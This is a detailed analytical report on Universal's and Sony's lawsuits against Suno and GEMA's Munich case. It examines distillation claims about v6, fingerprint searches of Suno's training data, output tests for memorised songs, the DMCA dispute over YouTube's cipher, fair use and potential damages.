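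The complaint names the technique as knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. There are two common ways to do it. In one, the new model copies the older model's probabilities. Suppose a reggae track has reached a certain point, and the older model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. A recording would show only the token that actually came next, but the older model also shows how plausible the alternatives were. The training program can use all three in a penalty:

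L = -Σ qₖ ln pₖ

qₖ is the older model's probability for token k, and pₖ is the new model's. If the new model starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the penalty is 0.89. It reaches its minimum, 0.80, when the two models' probabilities match.

This works most easily when both models divide sound into the same tokens, which may not be true of a model that Suno built from the ground up. The other way, which avoids this problem, is to train the new model on the older model's songs as if they were ordinary recordings, using songs generated for the purpose or ones that users have already made. The labels' description of value passing through the older models' songs fits this approach better.

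Distillation is a common way to make a small, fast model from a large one, and Suno may have made v6-mini from v6 that way. The labels object to using the older models as the source.

Remarks by Suno's chief executive, Shulman, give their allegation some support. According to Schwarzkopp, he said on Billboard's podcast *On The Record* that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. If Suno trained v6 on the outputs themselves, the labels' main factual claim is correct. But Shulman could instead have meant that Suno studied how people reacted to those outputs.

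PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) lists three claims in the complaint, two for copying recordings and one for bypassing YouTube's protection. Its summary doesn't mention v6. The argument about v6 therefore seems to extend the copying claims rather than form a separate claim, and much of the suit would remain even if the labels were wrong about v6.

### Suno's explanation of its user data

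Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data in v6 is preference data, not audio that users uploaded. The generator makes two versions of a song for each request. Suno records signs of which version the user preferred and uses them to learn what people are likely to enjoy.

A common method is to train a separate program that gives each song a score. If songs A and B have scores a and b, the program predicts the chance that a listener prefers A:

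P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a listener chooses A is 73 percent. If listeners keep choosing B, the training program lowers A's score and raises B's. After many such comparisons, the developer tunes the music generator to produce songs that score well. Suno hasn't said whether it used this method.

If it did, the process still used songs from the older models, because the scoring program has to analyse both songs in a pair to learn why people chose one of them. Suno's distinction between uploaded audio and preferences therefore leaves out the songs that its own models generated, which are the audio most relevant to the labels' allegation.

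The new model would still learn much less this way than by imitating the songs. Each choice between two songs provides at most one bit of information about what listeners want. With the codec in Meta's MusicGen, a three-minute song is 396,000 bits, and a model trained to imitate the song has to predict all of them. Preferences can teach a model that people like a louder chorus but are a poor way to teach it what a chorus sounds like, so v6 would have had to learn that from licensed recordings or from older songs used as training examples.

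Suno's reply to the new suit doesn't settle which it did, at least as the foreign press translated it. *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, says that according to a spokesperson, Suno trained v6 with licensed content, community interactions and the team's accumulated learning. *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (Begeek, 2026) has "users' creations", in French, instead of "community interactions". Interactions could be clicks and ratings, while creations would be songs. Both outlets may have been translating the same vague English phrase.

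Suno's terms of service give the company a permanent licence to improve its models with what users submit and what the models generate for them. The terms don't show whether Suno used this material to train v6.

Training v6 on songs generated by the older models would not necessarily mean training it on copies of the labels' recordings. In its answer to the first suit, Suno noted that the labels do not appear to claim that its models' outputs infringe the recordings at issue. US copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new performance that resembles them is generally lawful. Suno's v6 could learn how a Motown rhythm section plays from an output that contains no audio from any Motown record.

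The labels try to get around this by arguing that the outputs are valuable for training only because the older models learned from the labels' recordings, whether or not any sound from those recordings survives. That is probably true technically, but it is less clear that copyright covers value passed on through so many steps. The argument would be stronger for any song that an older model had memorised and could partly reproduce.

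### The California disclosure

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. The summary must cover details such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items and whether the developer licensed them, but it doesn't have to list individual songs.

Suno's disclosure for its music models lists licensed music and users' content and activity as the main sources of its more than 100 million music files. This list can't be complete for the models Suno offered in July, when its spokesperson cited the disclosure in response to the leak, because it omits the YouTube audio Suno has admitted using. The current text fits Brody's description of v6 much better, so Suno probably wrote or revised it with the new models in mind.

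If so, the disclosure supports the labels' version. Most of the 100 million music files are probably songs that Suno's older models made, because a list of preferences would not contain that many music files and the licensed catalogues are unlikely to.

Suno could have used those files only to train a program that scores songs, or for another purpose in the disclosure, such as separating vocals from instruments. The disclosure covers Suno's music models together and doesn't give the number of files v6 was trained to imitate.

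## Rights holders' tests for particular songs in the training data

The comments quoted from the leaked code list platforms and hours of audio but no individual songs, so rights holders have had to find out in other ways whether Suno trained on particular works. Universal and Sony searched the training data under court supervision. Both companies and GEMA also prompted Suno's models to see which existing songs the models would reproduce.

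### The search inside Suno's training data

Before the labels sued, Suno refused to tell them what it had trained on, so they had to wait for discovery. According to UMG and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026), their experts began inspecting Suno's source code on 26 February 2025. On 15 April they began inspecting its training data in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers. The labels could read Suno's code more than a year before 404 Media reported on part of it, although a court order limits what they can publish.

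The labels had far too many files to check by ear, so they used Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by audio fingerprinting. Record companies routinely send it their releases, so it has a large catalogue for comparison. In November 2025, the experts spent two weeks in the secure room making a fingerprint of each audio file. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, and the comparison finished on 2 January 2026.

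Each match gave the artist, the title and the company that had supplied the recording to Audible Magic. It also gave the recording's ISRC, an international code that distinguishes, for example, a studio version of a song from a live one.

The labels say the search matched millions of their recordings. They put forward 61,026 of them, which they call "only a small fraction". If "millions" means at least two million, that is at most about 3 percent of the matches.

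They also call the list representative, but they did not draw it at random. Sony looked for matched recordings that it had registered with the US Copyright Office and compared their ISRCs by hand. Universal included recordings from earlier lawsuits and the complete discographies of some artists, after consulting the artists' representatives. This is sensible for a lawsuit, but the list can't show how much of Suno's data was jazz or came from the 1980s.

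The exact number also varies. UMG and Sony Music's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with the same motion, gives about 60,304 recordings, and the labels' second suit covers 60,202. The May filings don't explain the first difference, about 1 percent.

The public copies of those filings black out two more useful numbers: the total number of audio files in the training data and the number that matched the labels' recordings. Suno argued that competitors could use the total to benchmark their own systems. UMG and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Impoundment* (2026) replies that a single total reveals nothing about how Suno built its models. With both numbers, outsiders could estimate the labels' share of the training data and check whether the leaked code lists most of it.

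### How a fingerprint match works

The court papers don't explain how Audible Magic computes its fingerprints. One common method is to pick out the strongest points in a recording's spectrogram and pair them, such as a peak at 440 hertz with one at 660 hertz half a second later. The software turns each pair's frequencies and the time between them into a short code, then stores the code with its position in the recording.

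Suppose an unknown file has codes at 10, 12 and 15 seconds that also occur at 40, 42 and 45 seconds in Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode". The difference is 30 seconds each time, so the file is probably a copy that starts half a minute into the record. One shared code could be a coincidence, but hundreds with the same time difference almost never are. Compression destroys some codes but usually leaves enough for a match.

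A cover normally doesn't match the original's fingerprint, because another band won't play every note at the same moment with the same sound. Fingerprinting therefore identifies a particular recording, whereas recognising the tune alone doesn't show which version Suno copied.

Most false matches come from sound that two recordings share. A hip-hop track may sample an old soul record, or two producers may have bought the same drum loop. Others can come from errors in the catalogue, for example if a distributor submitted music it didn't own. The software may also miss a sped-up upload, and it can't identify a recording that nobody has submitted.

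The labels' filings give no error rate. The labels' staff checked registrations and ownership, but the filings don't mention anyone listening to the matched files. If one match in a thousand were wrong, about 61 of the 61,026 recordings would not belong on the list. Those errors would affect any damages for those recordings, but would hardly change the conclusion that Suno had copied a great deal of the labels' music.

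A correct match shows that the file was in the data Suno provided for inspection, but not which model, if any, was trained on the recording. Because that inspection took place in 2025, the data may include recordings that Suno collected after its engineers wrote the leaked comments.

### Suno's objections to the search

Suno (2026) opposed the labels' request to add the recordings to their first case. It argued that the labels had moved too slowly, that adding so many works would burden Suno unfairly, and that the change would make the case less efficient. None of these arguments depends on whether Audible Magic identified the recordings correctly.

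Suno didn't have to dispute individual matches at that stage and may do so later. But attacking the technology in general would be awkward for Suno, because it announced in October 2024 that it would use Audible Magic to screen the audio users upload.

Suno's most substantial objection is that a match shows which company supplied a recording to Audible Magic, but that company may not own the copyright. Suno wants to see the contracts through which the labels acquired each recording from its artist. It says that evidence about the 560 works in the original complaint shows why this matters, but the details are blacked out in the public copy of its brief.

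Suno also objected to the labels learning which of their competitors' recordings were in the data. In October 2025, the two sides agreed on a procedure that kept this information from the labels. Warner and independent companies therefore can't use the labels' results to check whether the search also found their music.

Music Business Worldwide reported that Judge Saylor refused in August to add the recordings to the first case. Neither side appears to have tested the matches at a hearing since.

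### The labels' output tests

Before the labels had access to the training data, they looked for signs of it in the songs Suno generated. They entered the lyrics of a well-known song along with a description of the recording, such as its decade, genre and type of singer, and compared the results with the original. They drew up their first list of 560 works from these tests and from soundalikes reported in the press.

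In their August 2026 complaint, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment describe the following examples.

| Original song | Similar outputs | Artist named in the quoted prompt? | Closest resemblance described |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Johnny B. Goode" | 29 | No | Melody of the first two lines, nearly identical |
| "Rock Around the Clock" | 10 | Yes | First four lines, with many identical notes |
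| "Great Balls of Fire" | 10 | Yes | Rhythm of the title line and a large leap up to "great" |
| "The Thrill Is Gone" | 6 | By nickname | Identical pitches in the opening phrase |
| "I Got You (I Feel Good)" | 1 | No prompt quoted | Melody of one phrase |

Two lines of nearly identical melody are much harder to explain by chance than one leap on a word that a singer would naturally stress. The labels moved the originals into the key of Suno's versions before comparing the scores. This is reasonable, since a tune remains recognisable in any key, but it means matching pitches in their transcriptions don't show that Suno used the original key.

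The labels don't say how many songs they generated. Finding 29 versions that resemble "Johnny B. Goode" in 30 attempts would be very different from finding them in 3,000. In their May brief, UMG and Sony Music write that "very-specific" patterns of prompts could "sometimes" produce similarities, so many attempts evidently failed.

Another example doesn't rely on melody. A Suno song called "Rains of Castamere" opens with the spoken signature, or tag, of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not refer to him. A model is very unlikely to generate a particular producer's tag by chance, but the tag doesn't identify the recording Suno used because CashMoneyAP put it on many tracks.

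The labels' proposed complaint includes a weaker example, a Suno song that opens with Jason Derulo's name sung much as he sings it on his own records. The song is titled "Jason Derulo", so the user may have supplied the name. The words alone are therefore not informative, though the way the model sang them could be.

### GEMA's tests of six songs

GEMA used a similar method in Munich, but for a different purpose. The case covered "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Simmons & Simmons note that it concerned the compositions (the music and words), not the recordings.

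Each prompt contained the song's lyrics, title and style, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The prompts didn't specify the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA ran identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and documented the outputs that most resembled the originals.

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the songs. GEMA used the outputs to show that the models had also memorised them, meaning that they had retained the songs closely enough to reproduce recognisable parts. The court agreed, finding the matches too long and complex to be accidental. Morrison Foerster expects any appeal to focus partly on the prompts.

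GEMA's results also help in judging the labels' tests, because they show that entering lyrics can make Suno reproduce the tune of a song it is known to have trained on. But the likelihood of a false alarm is unknown, since the results don't show how often the same method would produce a convincing resemblance to a song that was never in the training data.

### Whether the prompts forced a match

Suno has responded to both sets of tests by blaming the people who wrote the prompts. In its August 2024 answer, Suno called the labels' tests apparent "efforts to misuse the tool" and said its safeguards normally work well. In Munich, according to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the songs were not recognisable in the outputs and that any similarity came mainly from GEMA's prompts.

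This is partly right. Lyrics narrow the possibilities considerably, because the stresses in a line suggest a rhythm, and a request for a 12-bar blues largely determines the chords. Two songwriters given the same words and style might well write similar rhythms. The labels also designed their prompts to find specific songs, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from "a happy song about my dog".

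Neither lyrics nor a style description contains a melody, so if a model repeatedly sets the words of "Daddy Cool" to the song's own tune, it must have learned the connection somewhere.

Suno's argument that its models contain only mathematical patterns doesn't change this. A model may be trained on the same words with the same tune many times, in the original, remixes and live versions. It then gives that tune a high probability whenever those words appear, even though it holds no audio file.

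Repetition is a more serious problem. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a resemblance by chance, the probability of at least one in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model that was not trained on a song sets its lyrics to a new tune, picking each note at random from three equally likely options. Each attempt has a 1 in 81 chance of matching a particular four-note sequence. The chance of at least one match is about 5 percent in four attempts and 89 percent in 176, so a four-note match chosen from 176 outputs would be almost no evidence that the song was in the training data.

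The chance of matching 20 notes by coincidence is about 1 in 3.5 billion per attempt, or about 1 in 20 million over 176 attempts. Real melodies repeat phrases and favour certain notes, so the true odds of a coincidence are higher. But a long match, unlike a short one, is still strong evidence even if someone picked it from many outputs.

The number of failed attempts matters more for judging how often the model reproduces a song than for judging whether it learned the song. One close copy in 176 attempts can show that the model learned the tune, but a user who tried the prompt once or twice would seldom get such a copy.

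As a control, testers could commission new songs in the same styles, keep them unpublished and run their lyrics through Suno as many times as the famous songs' lyrics. Listeners who didn't know which songs were new could then judge whether Suno's versions resembled the originals. If the versions resembled the unpublished tunes just as often, the prompts would explain the results. Neither the labels' complaint nor the law firms' accounts of the Munich case mention a control.

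Suno's v6 might be a rough substitute if Suno trained it without Universal's and Sony's recordings, as it says. Testers could compare its outputs with the labels' examples from older models. But v6 could still have learned famous tunes from licensed covers or from songs that older models generated.

### What a resemblance proves about training

Even a perfect copy of the melody of "Johnny B. Goode" wouldn't show that Suno had copied Chuck Berry's recording, because many bands have recorded the song and a model could learn the tune from any of them. This hardly matters to GEMA, which represents songwriters, because a cover uses the same composition. The labels own particular recordings, so they need the more specific evidence that fingerprinting provides.

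A recognisable voice points more directly to a recording than a melody does. The labels say that the Suno song "Prancing Queen", made with the prompt "70s pop", has vocals that even ABBA's biggest fan would struggle to distinguish from the band's. If so, the model probably learned from ABBA's records, but the voice alone doesn't identify which ones. Listeners who expect to hear ABBA may hear a stronger resemblance than others would.

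A failed test also doesn't prove that a song is absent. Models tend to memorise works that appear often in their training data, where a hit may appear dozens of times and an obscure album track once. Output tests therefore work best for famous songs. The labels identified 560 works through their prompts and press reports, but the fingerprints matched millions. The public filings don't include the number of those 560 that the fingerprints confirmed, which would be a good measure of the output tests' accuracy.

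In its September 2026 answer, Suno denied that similarities in its outputs "betray" training on the labels' recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno has said since 2024 that its training data presumably included recordings the labels own, so it is disputing what the similarities prove rather than claiming it avoided the labels' music.

### Datasets that circulate among developers

Other investigators have examined music collections outside Suno's own systems. In September 2025, the International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP), a trade body, gave Billboard evidence about AI companies' use of music. The labels say in their complaint that this evidence included "private datasets" showing that Suno had scraped recordings from YouTube.

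The labels don't name the datasets or explain how ICMP obtained them or linked them to Suno. "Private" could mean Suno's internal files, which would be direct evidence if genuine. It could also mean collections that developers share among themselves, and ICMP would then need other evidence that Suno had used them. The labels' description is therefore too vague to establish that Suno used any particular dataset. It also adds little about YouTube, because Suno had already told the labels in May 2025 that it downloaded audio from the site.

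The Atlantic made four datasets searchable in June 2026. Finding a song in one of them doesn't show that Suno downloaded the dataset or trained a model on it. Overlap between the dataset and Suno's data wouldn't show this either, because any two developers who independently collect popular music from YouTube will end up with many of the same songs.

Shared mistakes would be better evidence. If a dataset attached the wrong lyrics to 50 songs and Suno's metadata had the same 50 errors, the two would almost certainly have a common source. A matching list of unusual file names would also help. Suno's hours of Jamendo audio nearly match the total in the published research dataset, which is weaker evidence of the same kind.

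### How the tests compare with the leaked code

The leaked code and the rights holders' tests answer different questions, so they rarely contradict each other.

| Evidence | What it identifies | Does it show the source of the audio? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked code | Datasets and hours | Partly, through the datasets' names | Names no songs |
| Audible Magic search | Particular recordings | No | Doesn't show which model used them |
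| Labels' output tests | Songs, voices and a producer tag | No | Unknown number of attempts |
| GEMA's output tests | Six compositions | No, but Suno didn't dispute that it was YouTube | GEMA selected the closest outputs |
| Circulating datasets | Songs available to developers | Sometimes | No established link to Suno |

The Audible Magic search and the leaked code both indicate that Suno had a large amount of commercial music. The nine datasets probably contained between four and nine million tracks, most of them from YouTube Music, so a few million matches with Universal's and Sony's catalogues would be plausible even if Suno had no other music.

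But the labels also say that their experts analysed "petabytes of data", which suggests a much larger collection. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The 381,813 hours in the leaked code would take up about 0.02 petabytes as ordinary compressed audio, or 0.24 petabytes as uncompressed CD-quality audio. Suno may have stored several copies in different formats, and lawyers may use "petabytes" loosely. If neither explains the difference, it suggests that the leaked list covers only part of what Suno collected.

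Neither source traces any of the labels' recordings from a website to a model. The labels' experts have inspected both the code and the audio, so they may be able to connect the two, but they haven't done so publicly.

GEMA's six songs are the exception, because Suno disputed neither where it got them nor that it trained v3.5 and v4 on them.

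## What the download method means in court

If a US court finds that Suno's copying was fair use, the labels can't recover damages for it, however many recordings Suno used. Their claim about YouTube could survive that finding, because Section 1201(a) of US copyright law prohibits bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defense to that.

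### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, treats access controls and copy controls differently. An access control stops people from reaching a work without permission, as a password does on a subscription film site. A copy control lets people watch or listen but stops them from making copies. The law bans trafficking in tools designed to break either kind, but it bans the act of breaking only for access controls. Someone who breaks a copy control may infringe copyright by making the copy, but can still argue that the copy was fair use.

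Suno admits that it used YT-DLP, so much of the claim depends on whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access to songs or only copying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings replies to Suno's argument* quotes Suno's brief, which defines access controls as measures that stop people "viewing, reading, or listening to works without proper authorization". Anyone can hear a song on YouTube without paying or logging in, so Suno says the cipher only makes copying harder.

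The labels reply that access can be partial. YouTube lets the public hear a song through its player but doesn't give them the media file, and the labels say the cipher controls access to that file. The law's definition, which doesn't mention payment, gives them some support. A measure controls access if people ordinarily need "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

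### The ruling in Udio's case

Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York was the first to rule on the question, on 15 April 2026, when Udio asked him to dismiss Sony's claim. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* reports that he relied on cases about encrypted DVDs. Someone who buys a DVD can watch it as often as they like, but only on a licensed player, and courts have treated the encryption as an access control.

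Udio said the cipher works differently. Hellerstein answered that the complaint didn't describe the cipher in enough detail to tell whether the difference mattered, and that Udio could raise the argument again once there was more evidence. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that he ruled the same way in May on a claim that also covers Spotify.

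The labels sent the first ruling to Judge Saylor the next day. Suno's *Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) objected that Hellerstein had spent only two paragraphs on the issue and had disregarded the usual standard for judging a complaint.

### Judge Saylor's order of 18 August

Saylor (2026) gave a much fuller answer in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above him has interpreted the provision, so he looked at rulings from elsewhere in the country.

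One case concerned VidAngel, which used third-party software to decrypt and copy film discs. VidAngel argued that the encryption couldn't be an access control because the company could have decrypted the same discs with a licensed player. The appeals court held that permission to decrypt a disc one way did not extend to other ways. Saylor considered YouTube similar because its player is the authorised way to reach a recording. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc.

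Suno relied on a case about Lexmark printers, which checked that customers were using the company's own toner cartridges. Lexmark said this check controlled access to the printer's software, but anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Saylor found nothing in Suno's case so far to suggest that people could readily reach YouTube's recordings without its player.

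Cases about borrowed passwords could still help Suno. In one, a company entered a website with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the company had not circumvented the login, because it had used the login as designed, though without permission. Saylor wrote that YT-DL and YT-DLP might similarly use an issued key, might bypass the cipher, or might fall somewhere in between.

Each side can draw an argument from how YT-DLP works. The program takes its unscrambling instructions from the player that YouTube sends to every visitor, which resembles entering a valid password. But YouTube gives those instructions to its own player, not to a download program. VidAngel lost because it used unauthorised software when the studios had authorised only licensed players.

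Saylor decided only that the labels' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. He did not decide how YouTube's player handles the cipher or what the two programs do. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court used the same reasoning to let the independent artists' claim proceed.

Suno also argues that the labels lack standing to bring the claim, according to PayAuthors. One possible reason is that YouTube, not the labels, built and runs the cipher.

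### The fair use dispute

US courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Songs are highly creative and Suno copied whole recordings, so Suno's defence depends mostly on purpose and market effect.

In its answer to the second suit, Suno says any copying took place in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make a new product. In Munich, it said it copied songs to extract information about style and structure, not for people to listen to. This is a reasonable description of training, but the labels say the new product competes with the old ones.

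Their theory, known as market dilution, is that a generator can produce songs so quickly and cheaply that they take listeners and income from human musicians, even if no song copies another. The labels' second complaint cites Deezer's figure that AI tracks make up more than half of daily uploads. That figure covers uploads from every generator and doesn't measure what people play. To show harm, the labels would need evidence that listeners or licensees chose Suno's songs over their recordings.

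Whether competition from lawful songs should count as harm is also disputed. Music Business Worldwide reports that the labels are not currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings, though they may do so if discovery shows that outputs contain parts of those recordings.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution in cases authors brought over language models. William Alsup, ruling on Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria, ruling on Meta, thought dilution could often defeat fair use but found that the authors had offered no real evidence of it. Both judges rejected the argument that authors lose money simply because a developer didn't pay for a training licence.

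The labels may have an easier time than the authors. A generated song can replace a recorded one in a playlist or an advertisement, whereas few people would read a chatbot's output instead of a particular novel. Suno's licences from Warner and BMG also show that companies will pay to train on music, although a court that followed Alsup and Chhabria would give little weight to those lost fees.

Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* reports that the US government sided with developers on the general question in 2026, saying they can train on copyrighted content without infringing. Courts don't have to follow that view.

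### Copies from unlawful sources

Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) explains that this is why the download method matters so much to the labels. Even if Saylor accepted Suno's argument about training, the labels could still argue that Suno had started with pirated copies.

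Chhabria, by contrast, considered Meta's downloading of pirated books together with its purpose, which was training, and found both to be fair use on the evidence before him. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. His later *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, let the authors add a claim for contributory infringement, meaning helping others to infringe. Suno is unlikely to face similar claims over YouTube, because YT-DLP downloads files without sharing them.

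Suno's case also differs from Anthropic's. The pirate libraries had no right to the books they offered, but record companies put many of the songs on YouTube themselves, so those songs came from a lawful source even if downloading them was unlawful. If the cipher is an access control, the labels can argue that Suno broke the law to get each protected file. If it is only a copy control, they can still point to YouTube's ban on downloads, but breaking a website's terms is a weaker reason to call a copy pirated.

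Alsup's ruling could also hurt Suno because he objected to Anthropic keeping a general-purpose library as well as to how it got the books. Suno would need to show that it kept its recordings for training and not as a permanent collection. The backups described in the Munich judgment could make that harder to show.

### The Munich court's jurisdiction and its view of stream ripping

Munich Regional Court I appears to be the only court so far to have decided whether Suno's training was lawful. GEMA sued there in January 2025, and the court heard the case on 9 March 2026.

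Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) covers training in the United States as well as Suno's service in Germany. German law allows a collecting society to bring several claims against one infringer before a single court. Suno argued that this rule only determines which German court hears a case, but the judges disagreed. They applied US law to the training, and German law to the models stored in Germany and the songs those models produced. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the judgment the first European ruling to find that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability.

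Suno told the court that it had taken the six songs only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. These dates match the apparent age of the leaked code.

Suno also made its argument about copy controls in Munich, where the judges held that the cipher was an effective protection measure under German law even though Suno had got past it. They reasoned that nobody would need a law against circumventing protection measures if those measures were perfect.

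German law protects measures against both copying and access, so this finding doesn't answer the question before Saylor. But PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the Munich judges also classified the cipher as an effective measure under section 1201(a), a question both US judges had left open. Saylor doesn't have to follow the Munich judges, and part of their reasoning may help Suno, because they described the cipher as preventing downloads of songs that people can already hear, which sounds like a copy control.

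### Text and data mining

German law, following an EU directive, lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns and trends. This exception covers only works they can lawfully access, and copyright owners can opt out. Suno relied on it to defend any copies inside its models.

The court rejected that defence for two reasons, as Morrison Foerster explain. First, the exception covers preparatory copies, such as those a developer makes when converting songs into a machine-readable form. It doesn't cover songs that remain in the finished model, because those copies aren't used for further analysis. Second, Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed the cipher to download them.

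The ruling on access could affect more developers than the ruling on memorisation, because it would deny them the exception for any song they obtained this way, even if their model could not reproduce the song.

Suno also argued that it had met its copyright duties by publishing the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. The court held that such a summary helps owners enforce their rights and does not replace a licence.

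### Copies inside the model

Suno had stored versions 3.5 and 4 on servers in Germany to give users there faster responses. The court held that the models contained copies of the six songs, although no audio file was inside them. It compared them to MP3 files, which also discard detail but still count as copies. Under German law, a copy only has to let people perceive the work indirectly, and users could do that by entering a prompt.

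Suno replied that its models' parameters are too small to store even 1 percent of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the models had memorised six songs. The court's reasoning is fair, since a model can memorise a few songs without memorising the rest.

The judges at Munich Regional Court I also cited research by Roh and colleagues, who gave music models nonsense words with the rhythm and rhymes of real lyrics. Suno was especially likely to produce music close to the original song. This suggests its model had linked melodies to the sound of the words, so a filter that checks only for exact lyrics could miss such prompts.

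By contrast, the High Court in London found in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. Simmons & Simmons note that an appeal was due to be heard on 10 November 2026. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because one model may memorise works that another does not.

The Munich court held Suno responsible for the songs GEMA generated, even though GEMA had typed the prompts. It rejected one of GEMA's claims under the right to make a work available to people whenever they choose, because it didn't think a song requiring up to 176 attempts met that description. It upheld that claim under a broader right of communication to the public.

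### Fair use in Munich

The court rejected Suno's fair use defence, mainly because the models could produce music substantially similar to the songs they were trained on. It distinguished the rulings on Anthropic and Meta because neither case involved such outputs. It also took into account that Suno had obtained the songs unlawfully.

The court's reasoning on market harm is less convincing. PPC Land reports that the judges started from Suno's 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 and found a significant effect even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy. But that rate comes from prompts containing the full lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", which few visitors are likely to have entered. GEMA said people commonly enter existing lyrics, but Suno disputed this.

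The labels can cite the Munich judgment in their Boston case, but only for its reasoning. As long as they don't claim that Suno's outputs infringe, their case lacks the main fact that led the Munich court to depart from the American rulings.

### The Munich orders and a possible appeal

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States and to stop storing them in models in Germany. Suno must also stop offering such models there and stop distributing the altered versions of the songs. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

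Suno must disclose the extent of its infringement and the revenue it earned from it, and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. Neither order covers "Big in Japan" or "Forever Young". GEMA didn't seek damages for those two songs, possibly because it had no supplementary agreement with one of their three co-authors.

The direct effect may be small because the orders cover only six works, and Suno said in April that it no longer kept model weights in Germany. The court disregarded this statement because it came too late. The court added that only a binding promise, with a penalty for breaking it, would have removed the risk of repetition.

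GEMA can enforce each of the four prohibitions before the judgment becomes final if it provides €150,000 in security. Under German procedure, the losing side normally has a month from receiving the full judgment to appeal. That period has probably passed, but neither side appears to have announced an appeal.

The judges also refused to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. That court is considering a separate case, *Like Company v Google*, which may clarify the exception for text and data mining.

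### What the labels could recover

US law lets copyright owners claim a fixed sum for each infringed work instead of proving their losses. The usual range is $750 to $30,000, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The table gives the totals at both ends.

| Recordings | Total at $750 each | Total at $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 560, in the first suit | $420,000 | $84 million |
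| 61,026, which the labels tried to add | $45.8 million | $9.15 billion |
| 60,202, in the second suit | $45.2 million | $9.03 billion |

The $9.15 billion in many headlines is therefore a maximum, and more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book. At the same rate per recording, the 60,762 recordings in the two suits would cost Suno about $182 million.

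The labels also seek up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If every recording in the second suit counted as one act, the maximum would be about $150 million. That is far below the maximum for copyright infringement, but Suno might owe it even if its training was fair use.

### Two suits instead of one

The labels asked Saylor to add the 61,026 fingerprinted recordings to their original case. He refused on 18 August, the same day he allowed the claim about YouTube. He wrote in the order, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, that adding them would bring "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". He thought a decision on fair use would probably settle most of the case and that Suno was entitled to a timely one. He also said the labels could file a separate suit.

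They did so on 18 September, with 60,202 recordings, and the court also assigned that case to Saylor. According to PayAuthors, the complaint has separate infringement claims for recordings made before and after 1972, because federal law protects the older ones under different rules.

In its answer of 20 October, Suno raises several defences besides fair use. It accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, and argues that some of their registrations are invalid and some of their claims are too late. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and Suno began downloading the songs in the Munich case in the first half of 2023. But many courts start counting only when an owner could have discovered the infringement, and the labels didn't get access to Suno's training data until 2025.

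On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors reports that Suno said the two cases involve the same claims, facts and defences. Saylor had suggested in August that he might pause a parallel case for this reason, which improves Suno's chances. The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the request.

Also on 30 October, Saylor changed the schedule for the first suit. The deadline for exchanging factual evidence on the YouTube claim was 20 November 2026. The first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and motions asking him to decide the case without a trial are due on 22 June 2027, so a decision on fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) reported an earlier schedule, under which those motions were due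 on 14 August 2026.

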